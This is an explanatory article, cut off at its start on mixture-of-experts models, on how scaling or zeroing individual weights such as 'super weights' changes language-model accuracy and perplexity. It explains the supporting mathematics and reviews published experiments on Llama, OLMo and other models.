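# How a language model's accuracy changes when single parameters are scaled

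## Weights, scaling factors and benchmark scores

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts and which stay fixed afterwards. Researchers who have the model's files can change a single weight by hand to find out how much the trained model depends on its individual parts. In the simplest version, they multiply one weight w by a scaling factor s, leave every other weight unchanged, and record the model's scores on a set of standard tests. They then repeat the tests with other values of s. The model is unchanged at s = 1, while s = 0 sets the weight to zero, which effectively removes it.

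In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how scaling individual weights affects accuracy in several openly available models. In Llama-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights, they multiplied the weight at row 3968 and column 7003 of a matrix in the third layer by factors between 0.0 and 3.0, then measured accuracy on seven sets of test questions. The unaltered model averages about 70% across the seven sets. Setting the weight to zero destroys the model's ability to write text, while enlarging it appears to raise average accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point.

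### The parts of a transformer

Llama-7B is a transformer, like most current language models. Its input text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that update it. This vector is called the residual stream, and each position in it is called a channel. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model of the same family, has 2,048 channels.

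Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Neither overwrites the residual stream. A block takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, a rule that Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write in this form:

new H = H + F(norm(H))

Here H is the residual stream, F is the block, and "norm" is a normalization step. Blocks only add to the residual stream, so a large value that an early block adds to a channel stays there until a later block adds its negative.

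The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token it computes a set of shares, summing to one, over that token and the ones before it, and adds a mixture of their contents in those proportions. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. Given the normalized vector h of one token, it computes

y = D(SiLU(Gh) ⊙ Uh)

where G, U and D are matrices of weights: the gate, up and down projections. G and U each expand h into a longer list, of 8,192 entries in Llama-3.2-1B. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. D then brings the product back to the width of the residual stream. Each entry of the long list is a neuron, with its own row in G, its own row in U and its own column in D.

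The weight in the Llama-7B example is a single entry of D, which connects neuron 7003 to channel 3968. If the neuron has the value a at some token, the block adds w × a to that channel, along with the other neurons' contributions. Scaling the weight by s therefore changes the channel by (s − 1) × w × a and leaves the rest of that block's output unchanged. Any effect on the test scores must come through the later layers, which take the altered channel as part of their input.

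Before each block, the normalization layer rescales the vector to a standard size. The usual version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of channels. A learned scale then adjusts each channel. Before that adjustment, no entry can be larger than the square root (about 45 for 2,048 channels), however large it was originally.

An activation is a value that the network computes while it runs, as opposed to a weight, which it stores. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a handful of activations up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In Llama-2-7B they occur in two fixed channels, 1415 and 2533, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on what the text is about. Yu and colleagues traced such activations back to individual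 weights in the down projection. The weight they found in Llama-2-7B is in row 2533, which feeds channel 2533. They call a weight a super weight if setting it to zero ruins text generation, and they call the huge activation it produces a super activation.

The values become so large because the gate and up projections both grow with the input, so their product can grow with the input's square. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe the responsible feed-forward blocks as quadratic amplifiers, which respond to one direction of the input vector. The first token nearly always lines up with that direction. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention reduces to the same fixed linear map in every text. In the seven models they checked, more than 98% of the vocabulary triggers the spike when placed first. One or a few blocks near the end of the network then add values of opposite sign and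 cancel the spike.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this 2026 account, which assumes that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged at the tokens in question. They found that this roughly held in only one of the six models they examined, and they attribute the spike to a single input channel instead. In Llama-3.2-1B this is channel 894. At the first token of one test sequence its value was 8.8, while every other channel was below 2 in size, and the block's outputs can reach about 400. When they fed the block random vectors, moving the largest value into channel 894 produced the spike, but moving it into channel 0 or 1742 did not. When channel 894 is large, the output is approximately the square of its value times one fixed column of the down projection. In both accounts, the spike grows roughly with the square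 of the input and takes its shape from the down projection. A single entry of that matrix can therefore multiply one of the largest numbers in the network, so scaling it can matter much more than scaling its neighbours.

A language model does not need activations in the thousands to perform well. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models of seven billion weights from scratch and added a second normalization at the output of each block in one of them. Its largest activation was 520, compared with 3,818 in the standard model, and it predicted text slightly better. Findings about super weights in Llama-type models may well not carry over to models with other normalization.

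### Loss, perplexity and accuracy

After the last layer, one more matrix converts each token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Researchers average the loss over a long text.

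Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Yu and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.67, or an average loss of 1.74, for the unaltered Llama-7B on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 5.67 tokens would get the same perplexity. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) warn in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. A scaling experiment avoids this problem because it compares a model with an altered copy that splits text the same way.

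*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The question is what the Earth's core is mainly made of, and the options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. For models without chat training, the testing software usually appends each option to the question in turn, runs the model, and adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer, so the model does not have to write one. Accuracy is the share of questions for which that answer is correct, and it is called zero-shot accuracy if the prompt contains no worked examples. Yu and colleagues used the evaluation library that Biderman and colleagues maintain, which works this way.

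Every extra token lowers an option's total, which favours short options, so many tests divide the total by the option's length. Others list the options in the prompt and compare only the probabilities of the letters A to D. The published results that Gu and colleagues collected for Llama-2-7B on ARC-Challenge, the harder set of science questions, range from 43.2% to 53.7% depending on the set-up. A half-point gain from scaling a weight can therefore be meaningful only if everything else about the test stays the same.

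The score from guessing also differs from test to test. It is 50% on tests with two options, such as PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun or blank refers to). It is 25% on tests with four options, which are the two ARC sets, HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of a passage) and SciQ (science questions). In LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage without being given options, so guessing scores close to 0%. A model with no usable knowledge would therefore average about 29% over these seven tests, in line with the figure of around 30% that Yu and colleagues give.

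*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) includes a rescaling for comparing tests with different numbers of options. It subtracts the guessing rate from the score and divides the result by one minus the guessing rate. A score of 60% becomes 0.20 on a two-option test and 0.47 on a four-option test.

Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, while loss changes with any shift in the right answer's probability. Suppose the right answer is "iron", and the model gives it a probability of 0.30 and "magma" 0.40. A change to one weight that raises "iron" to 0.39 lowers the loss substantially, by 0.26, but the question still counts as wrong. If "iron" reached 0.41 while "magma" stayed at 0.40, the question would count as right. For this reason, Qian and colleagues found probability-based scores preferable for small models,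 though accuracy became more competitive as models grew.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the score on each ARC-Challenge question correlates with training compute. For the log-probability of the right answer, the correlation exceeded 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the available options, the correlation exceeded 0.75 on only 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened it further. An altered weight can therefore raise accuracy by making some wrong answers less probable, even if the right answers become no more probable.

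The number of answers that change depends on how many were already close. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, calls the gap between the log-probabilities of the two leading candidates the margin. A small disturbance changes the outcome only if it reduces the leader's advantage by more than the margin. Felicio studied next-token choices rather than test questions, in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models, but a multiple-choice answer depends on the same kind of comparison. Disturbances that change no answers on one test will therefore change some on another where the model has many near-ties.

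Scaling a parameter can turn some answers right and others wrong, and the change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the two counts. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposes counting flips, the answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If 24 answers out of 1,000 turn right and 20 turn wrong, 44 answers have flipped, but accuracy rises by only 0.4 percentage points, the same as if four had turned right and none wrong.

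### Stored weights, activations and relative change

A stored weight is used in the computation for every token, so scaling it affects them all. The size of the effect varies from token to token because the weight multiplies different activations. An experimenter can instead alter an activation at one layer and one token during a single run, without changing the weights. Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight of Llama-7B and then restored the super activation in the layer where it first appears. This repaired only part of the damage, which suggests that the weight contributes to the model's performance in other ways besides producing that activation.

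Multiplying a neuron's activation by s at every token has the same effect as multiplying the neuron's whole column in the down projection by s.

Scaling is a relative change, so its effect is proportional to the weight's size. A factor of 1.1 increases a weight of 2 by 0.2 and a weight of 0.01 by 0.001, and no factor changes a weight of zero. Adding the same amount to the weights of 2 and 0.01 would be an absolute change, which is proportionally far larger for the smaller weight.

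A good reason to prefer relative changes is that the absolute size of a weight is partly arbitrary. Doubling a neuron's row in the up projection and halving its column in the down projection leaves the model's output unchanged. Sun, Canziani and colleagues note that the learned scale of a normalization layer can similarly be moved into the next matrix without changing the output. A 10% change to one weight has the same effect before and after such rescaling, but a change of 0.01 does not. Size is also a poor guide to importance. For example, the super weight in Llama-7B is not the largest weight in the model.

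### Robustness, redundancy and fragility

Experimenters scale weights to learn about three properties of trained models, and everyday use of the words blurs them together.

A model is robust to a change if the change barely affects its scores. Robustness is always relative to a range of scaling factors and a measure. For example, accuracy may stay level between s = 0.5 and s = 2 while the loss rises slowly throughout that range.

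A model's accuracy may be robust to scaling a weight because of redundancy, meaning that other parts of the model can perform the same function when one part is missing. But a weight that does nothing gives the same flat accuracy curve, so scaling weights one at a time cannot distinguish the two cases. A better test is to zero two parts separately and then together. If zeroing either part alone lowers accuracy only slightly, but zeroing both lowers it by much more than the sum of the separate drops, each part can probably perform the other's function.

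A model is fragile where it depends on a single part, so that setting that part to zero removes an ability and nothing else in the model compensates. It can be fragile at one weight and robust almost everywhere else.

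## What the mathematics predicts

A model's robustness to scaling a given weight depends on how its loss changes as the scaling factor s moves away from 1. Calculus gives an estimate of that change from two numbers that can be computed from the unaltered model. The estimate is good for small changes in s but can be badly wrong at s = 0.

### The loss as a function of the scaling factor

Let L(s) be the average loss on some collection of text when the weight w has the value s × w. The gradient g is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases, and the curvature h is the rate at which g itself changes. Scaling adds (s − 1) × w to the weight, so the second-order Taylor expansion around s = 1 is

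L(s) − L(1) ≈ (s − 1) × wg + ½ (s − 1)² × w²h

The product wg is the weight's multiplicative sensitivity. Scaling the weight up by 1% changes the loss by about 0.01 × wg. If wg is negative, scaling the weight up slightly lowers the loss. The curvature term depends on the square of s − 1, so it hardly matters for a 1% change but can dominate for a 100% change.

Take an invented weight w = 2 with g = −0.005 and h = 0.01, so that wg = −0.01 and w²h = 0.04. The expansion then gives these changes in loss:

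| s | Gradient term | Curvature term | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| 0.5 | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.01 |
| 1.1 | −0.001 | +0.0002 | −0.0008 |
| 1.25 | −0.0025 | +0.00125 | −0.00125 |
| 1.5 | −0.005 | +0.005 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The loss is lowest at s = 1.25. In general, the minimum is at s − 1 = −wg/(w²h). For a model with a perplexity of 5.67, scaling the weight by 1.25 would lower the perplexity to 5.66, while setting the weight to zero would raise it to 5.84. As long as the curvature is positive, the estimate predicts that the loss can fall on only one side of s = 1. If the loss fell both when the weight shrank and when it grew, the cause would have to be something the estimate leaves out.

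Estimates of this kind go back to *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990). They wanted to shrink a network that read handwritten digits by deleting weights. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the error would have taken too long, so they estimated the effect from the expansion. Deleting a weight means setting s = 0, which gives −wg + ½w²h. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero, and so dropped the gradient term. They also ignored higher-order terms and any interaction between weights. They called the remaining term, ½w²h, the weight's saliency.

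Their network had 2,578 adjustable weights. The summed saliencies predicted the actual rise in error well until they had deleted about 800 weights (roughly 30%). Deleting weights in order of saliency also raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, later did the reverse for image networks, keeping the size of the gradient term and dropping the curvature, which is much slower to compute.

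### Weight-Adjusted Gradients

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, applied the gradient term to individual weights of language models. They define the score of a weight as

WAG = −w × g

which is the multiplicative sensitivity with its sign reversed. A weight with a positive score lowers the loss when it grows slightly, and a weight with a negative score lowers the loss when it shrinks slightly.

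For a nonzero weight w, the WAG score is minus the gradient of the loss L with respect to u = log|w|. Since w = ±e^u, with the sign fixed, dw/du = w. By the chain rule, dL/du = (dL/dw) × (dw/du) = gw = −WAG, where g = dL/dw. Adding a fixed amount to u multiplies w by a fixed factor, so the slope in u measures how the loss responds to a proportional change in w, whatever the weight's size.

The result extends to many weights at once. If each weight i grows by a small fraction εᵢ, the first-order change in loss is −Σ εᵢ × WAGᵢ. If the squares of the fractions must sum to r², then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the loss can rise by at most r times the length of the vector of WAG scores, to first order. It reaches this maximum when each εᵢ is proportional to −WAGᵢ. For example, if two weights have scores of 0.003 and 0.004, the vector has length 0.005. With r = 0.1, the most damaging change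 shrinks the weights by 6% and 8% and raises the loss by 0.0005. Shrinking only the higher-scoring weight, by 10%, raises the loss by 0.0004.

Datta and colleagues tested the score on LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. They trained the models on material for each task, then scored every weight in the attention and feed-forward matrices. They zeroed, or masked, the weights with the highest scores, the lowest scores or the largest scores regardless of sign, and, for comparison, equal numbers of weights chosen by gradient alone or by value alone. The tasks were writing short programs (HumanEval and an extended version of it), mathematical word problems (GSM8K) and HellaSwag.

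Removing about 1,500 weights from LLaMA3.2-3B, or one in every two million, left the share of exactly correct answers close to zero on most of the datasets. Removing comparison sets of the same sizes did not consistently cause collapse. In one GSM8K problem, Greg splits $20 equally with his three siblings, and the task is to find each person's share. Without the 8,000 weights with the largest absolute scores, Qwen3-4B repeated "Greg" over and over. Without the 8,000 lowest-scoring weights, it wrote fluently but divided by three instead of four. All six comparison copies answered correctly.

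The test shows that the score identifies weights the models depend on, but the first-order theory cannot explain the effect of removing them. The theory holds only for small ε, and zeroing a weight means ε = −1. Removing either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring weights made the models collapse. If the formula still applied, removing a set of weights would change the loss by the sum of their scores, so removing the highest-scoring weights would raise the loss and removing the lowest-scoring ones, whose scores are negative, would lower it. Datta and colleagues attribute the collapse to the most sensitive direction, but zeroing the lowest-scoring weights moves the model the opposite way, towards a lower predicted loss.

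The curvature term plausibly explains this. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) shows that in a well-fitted network, the curvature for a weight is close to the average squared derivative of the output with respect to that weight. A weight that strongly affects the output therefore has a high curvature, whatever the sign of its gradient. Weights with extreme values of wg probably also tend to have large values of w²h. If g is +0.005 instead of −0.005 in the invented example, zeroing the weight lowers the loss by 0.01 through the gradient term but raises it by 0.02 through the curvature term, so the loss rises overall.

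Even the second-order estimate may be poor at s = 0. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) points out that such estimates assume a small change and constant curvature along the way. Those assumptions are unlikely to hold for a weight that feeds one of the largest activations in the network.

### Why proportional changes are the natural probe

The absolute size of a feed-forward weight is partly arbitrary, as the example of doubling one row and halving a column illustrated. The algebra shows which measurements this affects. For a normalized input vector x, a neuron contributes

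d × SiLU(p · x) × (q · x)

to the block's output, where p is its row in the gate projection, q its row in the up projection and d its column in the down projection. Replace q by c × q and d by d / c, for any c other than zero. The two factors cancel, so the contribution is the same for every input. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the same identity for all neurons of a block together, with a separate factor for each.

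A weight in q is now c times as large, and its gradient is 1/c times as large, because the same absolute change is a smaller fraction of the weight. Their product is (cw) × (g/c) = wg, as before. The curvature shrinks by a factor of c², so w²h also stays the same. The whole curve L(s) is identical for the two versions, since multiplying cw by s has the same effect as multiplying w by s in the original.

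This symmetry does not apply to the gate row. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes that doubling the input to SiLU does not double its output. For example, SiLU(1) is 0.73, but SiLU(2) is 1.76 rather than 1.46. No change to the down projection can compensate for this for every input.

The loss does not change with c, so its derivative with respect to c is zero. The sum of wg over the neuron's row in the up projection therefore equals the sum over its column in the down projection. Scaling the whole row has the same effect as scaling the whole column by the same factor. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives the equivalent rule for simpler networks, where it links all the weights entering a neuron to all the weights leaving it.

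Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, shows that raw gradients can be misleading. Attention uses the query and key projection matrices only through their product, so multiplying one by c and dividing the other by c leaves the output unchanged. Kim proves that such rescalings can rank the parts of a model in any order by gradient size, provided the gradients are not zero. In the largest of 14 pruning audits, Kim made two versions of a text classifier, ELECTRA, with identical predictions and removed 22 attention heads from each according to their gradients. The selections differed in four heads. On a two-way sentiment test, one pruned version then classified 50.92% of sentences correctly, little better than guessing, and the other classified 94.84% correctly.

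These rescalings were deliberate, but eight published models that Kim examined already had some imbalance between paired matrices. Correcting it required scaling factors between 0.837 and 1.077.

Relative scaling does not remove every arbitrary choice. Within an attention head, the value and output matrices also act only through their product, so one can mix the channels between them with any invertible matrix, and apply its inverse on the other side, without changing the function the model computes. This mixing does change the individual entries and their sensitivities. A single weight's sensitivity is therefore easier to interpret in a feed-forward block, where the nonlinearity prevents this kind of mixing between neurons.

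### When one entry dominates a vector

The super weight in Llama-7B writes to the residual stream, and the next block works on a normalized copy of that stream. Suppose one entry has the value a and the squares of the other n − 1 entries sum to R². Before the learned scale, RMSNorm turns a into

√n × a / √(a² + R²)

and turns every other entry x into √n × x / √(a² + R²). If a is much larger than R, the normalized a is close to √n, whatever its exact value, and the others are close to √n × x / a. Doubling a then leaves its own normalized value almost unchanged and roughly halves all the others.

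For 2,048 channels, with a = 400 and every other entry equal to 1, the normalized values are 44.97 for the large entry and 0.112 for the others. With a = 800, they become 45.18 and 0.056. With a = 0, the others rise to 1.00, about nine times their value at a = 400. If a single weight supplies nearly all of a, scaling that weight mainly changes the strength of every other channel at the tokens where the spike occurs. Zeroing the weight also disturbs the normalized values much more than doubling it, although s changes by the same amount in both cases.

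The simulation in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) follows the same pattern. It starts from 100 random values and raises the largest in nine steps of 5, normalizing the vector each time. As the largest value grows, its normalized value levels off, and the slope relating the other values to their normalized versions falls.

Trained models appear to use this effect. According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), outliers work with normalization to rescale all the other features, and removing the outliers harms the model. A model with an explicit gate for the same adjustment can do as well or better with smaller outliers. This suggests one way scaling a super weight could help. If the other channels are slightly too strong or too weak at the affected tokens, some factor other than 1 will suit the later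 layers better, but the algebra does not determine whether that factor is above or below 1.

### Why a factor above 1 could raise a score

Scaling a trained weight can slightly improve a benchmark score, even though training has already adjusted the weight, because training lowers the average loss on the training text and a benchmark measures something else. Nothing in training pushes the slope of the benchmark score to zero at s = 1. Unless the slope happens to be zero, a small change in s in one direction or the other improves the score. This argument applies to the gaps between the log-probabilities of the answer options, which change smoothly, but not directly to accuracy, which changes in jumps.

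Le Cun and colleagues found a large mismatch of this kind when they removed an entire layer from an earlier digit-recognition network. The mean squared error, which training had minimized, rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on new digits, but the network misclassified fewer of the new digits. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that a language model with a worse loss after its initial training can do better on tasks after further training.

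Unlike this mismatch, weight decay, the common practice of shrinking weights slightly at every training step, gives a reason to prefer factors above 1 to factors below it. In its original form it adds a penalty of ½λw² for each weight to the loss, where λ sets the strength. The slopes of the loss and the penalty cancel at the minimum of their sum, so g + λw = 0 and wg = −λw², which is negative for every weight except those at zero. Enlarging any one of these weights slightly would lower the loss itself, because the penalty has held that weight below the size that minimizes the loss. The best factor is 1 + λ/h to second order. For the invented weight, λ = 0.0025 gives the factor of 1.25 found earlier.

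This argument is a mathematical derivation, not an experimental finding, and it assumes that training has reached the minimum. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that subtracts a fraction of each weight directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. AdamW also rescales each gradient, so the formula for the best factor doesn't hold exactly, even if the average push on the weight is still away from zero.

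The closest published test scales whole matrices, rows and columns. In *Learnable Multipliers*, Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026) observe that random gradient noise makes weight matrices grow during training, while weight decay shrinks them. The two effects balance at a size proportional to √(η/λ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, so the size depends on the training settings and may suit the data badly. When they varied this size for the output matrix and allowed no other adjustment of scale, the loss rose at the extremes. For the feed-forward matrices, it rose when the size was too large. Adding a learnable multiplier brought the loss back down.

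A model of about half a billion weights, trained on 200 billion tokens, scored higher with learned multipliers for the rows and columns of its weight matrices. Its average over seven benchmarks rose from 30.80% to 32.01% with the Adam optimizer and from 31.88% to 32.98% with Muon. Ordinary training evidently leaves some scales wrong, but they could be too large or too small, and the model learned these multipliers alongside its weights from the start. The experiment therefore does not establish that enlarging one weight in a finished model helps.

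Evidence on the sign of the effect is mixed. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that under standard weight decay the overall size of the weights keeps shrinking after the opening phase of training, which fits the idea that they end up too small. Datta and colleagues' layer averages fit it less well. If weight decay alone determined the slopes, every WAG score would equal λw² and each layer would have a positive average. They found averages close to zero in every layer, with positive and negative scores roughly balanced. They measured the scores on task questions instead of the original training text, and a slight positive tilt could be too small to notice. Still, for an individual weight, other influences on the slope seem to outweigh weight decay.

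### Changing several weights together

The expansion so far covers one weight. When two weights change together, it gains a cross term,

(s₁ − 1)(s₂ − 1) × w₁w₂h₁₂

where h₁₂ is the rate at which the gradient of one weight changes as the other increases. An experiment that scales one weight at a time keeps the other factor at 1, which makes the cross term zero however large h₁₂ is. No number of such experiments can reveal it.

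Suppose both weights have zero gradient and zeroing either one alone raises the loss by 0.01. If the cross term w₁w₂h₁₂ is 0.02, zeroing both raises the loss by 0.04, twice the sum of the separate effects. If it is −0.02, zeroing both leaves the loss unchanged. At a minimum of the loss, the cross term must lie between these two values, since otherwise some combination of changes to the two weights would lower the loss.

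By the same reasoning, removing n weights together can increase the loss by up to n times the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. The 1,500 weights that Datta and colleagues removed from LLaMA3.2-3B form more than a million pairs, so the joint effect could be severe even if the individual effects add up to very little. At a minimum of the loss, the second-order formula also predicts that if removing either of two weights alone leaves the loss unchanged, removing both will too. It therefore misses neurons that matter only jointly because each can fully replace the other.

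Hassibi and Stork found large cross terms in every problem they studied. One of their networks used nine weights to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Optimal Brain Damage and the rule of deleting the smallest weight both deleted a weight that the network needed, and retraining could not repair the damage. Hassibi and Stork's method deleted an unnecessary weight instead. It uses the full table of curvatures and cross terms, and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. For a model with seven billion weights, that table would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to look for joint effects by changing selected groups of weights and measuring the result.

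## Setting one weight to zero

Testing every weight of Llama-7B in turn would take far too long, so Yu and colleagues run the model once on a short prompt and use its activations to pick a few candidates. They then set these weights to zero and measure how much the model's performance drops.

### Finding a super weight

The method relies on the arithmetic of the down projection. For each token, the block's output in channel j is a sum over its neurons,

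y_j = W_j1 × x_1 + W_j2 × x_2 + ...

where x_k is the value of neuron k and W_jk is the weight in row j and column k. In Llama-7B the sum has 11,008 terms. If one neuron has an exceptionally large value and its weight for channel j is also exceptionally large, their product outweighs all the other terms, and y_j is approximately W_jk × x_k. The position of the spike in the input then gives the column of the weight, and the position of the spike in the output gives its row.

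Yu and colleagues record the largest value entering and leaving the down projection in each layer. In Llama-7B, the input has a large spike only in layer 2 (the third layer, counting from 0), at neuron 7003, and the output of that layer has a spike in channel 3968. The weight connecting the two spikes is at position [3968, 7003]. Yu and colleagues set this weight to zero, run the prompt again and look for another pair of spikes, repeating this until the largest activations are much smaller.

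Most of the models examined have between one and three super weights, but OLMo-7B has four and Phi-3-mini has six. Super weights in the same model often feed the same channel. The three in Llama-30B are all in row 5633, and the four in OLMo-7B are all in row 269, although they are spread over several layers. Chat training does not seem to move them. In Llama-2-7B-chat and an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, they are in the same positions as in the original models.

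In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, because one prompt is weak evidence for a permanent property of a model. The same nine weights produced the largest spikes in every passage. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so a weight may reliably produce a spike without being essential. The search could also miss an essential weight that produces no spike.

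### The damage to Llama-7B

Yu and colleagues compared the unaltered model with three altered copies. In the first, they zeroed the super weight. In the second, they kept the super weight but zeroed the 7,000 largest of the other weights. In the third, described earlier, they zeroed the super weight but restored the super activation.

| Test | Unaltered | Super weight zeroed | 7,000 others zeroed | Super activation restored |
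|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 41.81 | 19.80 | 41.47 | 26.60 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.29 | 39.60 | 74.83 | 54.63 |
| HellaSwag | 56.93 | 30.68 | 56.35 | 56.93 |
| LAMBADA | 73.51 | 0.52 | 69.88 | 12.79 |
| PIQA | 78.67 | 59.90 | 78.51 | 67.95 |
| SciQ | 94.60 | 39.40 | 94.40 | 61.70 |
| WinoGrande | 70.01 | 56.12 | 69.14 | 70.01 |
| Average accuracy (%) | 70.11 | 35.14 | 69.22 | 50.09 |
| WikiText-2 perplexity | 5.67 | 1,211 | 6.08 | 721 |

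Setting one weight, called the super weight, to zero lowered the model's accuracy by 35 percentage points and raised its average loss per token on WikiText-2 from 1.74 to 7.10. Setting 7,000 other weights to zero, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by less than one point.

Yu and colleagues describe the remaining accuracy as guessing, which slightly overstates the damage. Guessing would average about 29% on the seven tests, but the altered model scored 10 to 15 points above the guessing rate on ARC-Easy, PIQA and SciQ. It lost almost all its accuracy on LAMBADA, the only test that isn't multiple choice.

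Zeroing the super weight made the super activation 75% smaller, so other weights must supply the remaining quarter. Even a partial reduction can disturb later layers because of normalization. In the earlier 2,048-channel example, reducing the large entry from 400 to 100 lowers its normalized value only from 45.0 to 41.2, but raises the other channels from 0.11 to 0.41, so the next block would receive those channels at almost four times their usual strength.

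Yu and colleagues calculate that restoring the super activation recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because the restored copy's scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande match the unaltered model's to two decimal places. A full recovery on those tests would be surprising in a model with a perplexity of 721, so a copying error seems possible. On the other five tests, restoration recovered about 31% of the lost accuracy. On WikiText-2, it recovered only about 10% of the increase in loss. By all three measures, more than half of the damage remained. The restored copy still lacked the super weight's contributions to channel 3968 at all the other tokens.

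The altered model favours stopwords, which are very common words and punctuation marks. On average over 500 LAMBADA prompts, zeroing the super weight made "the" about twice as likely, the full stop five times as likely and the comma ten times as likely. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the unaltered model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues found the same shift towards stopwords in Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B.

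### Replication in ten models

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the zeroing experiment in ten models. For five, they used coordinates that they attribute to Yu and colleagues, whose 2024 directory has no entry for one of these models, Llama-3-8B. In the other five, they zeroed the two largest weights.

| Model | Weights zeroed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy (%) | WinoGrande (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
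| *Published coordinates* | | | | |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 | 61.6 → 49.3 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 | 67.5 → 62.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 | 73.5 → 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3 → 25.6 | 75.3 → 49.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8 → 25.1 | 73.9 → 48.2 |
| *Largest weights* | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3 → 82.2 | 73.3 → 73.6 |
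| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5 → 74.9 | 69.4 → 69.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3 → 66.3 | 60.9 → 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8 → 76.8 | 62.7 → 63.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9 → 85.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 |

The results at the published coordinates confirm the original finding. Perplexity rose at least several hundredfold in all five models, and ARC-Easy accuracy fell close to chance in four of them. Mistral-7B collapsed after a single weight was set to zero. The other four models had two, three or six weights set to zero at once, so the experiment does not show how much damage any one of those weights would do alone.

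The unharmed models do not support Subramanian and colleagues' conclusion that the effect is not universal, because their test zeroed each model's two largest weights, and a super weight need not be among them. Zeroing 7,000 other large weights did little harm in Llama-7B, so zeroing a model's two largest weights would probably be harmless whether or not it has a super weight elsewhere. Their own measurements also show that size is a poor guide. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 1.20, exceed those in OLMo-1B, at 0.83, yet zeroing the Qwen weights had no effect. Finding out whether these five models have super weights would require searching for activation spikes and zeroing the weights that cause them.

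### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models replace each feed-forward block with a set of smaller ones, called experts. For every token, a component called the router selects a few experts, and the model adds their outputs. These mixture-of-experts models might seem less likely to depend on any single weight, since most experts do not process most tokens.

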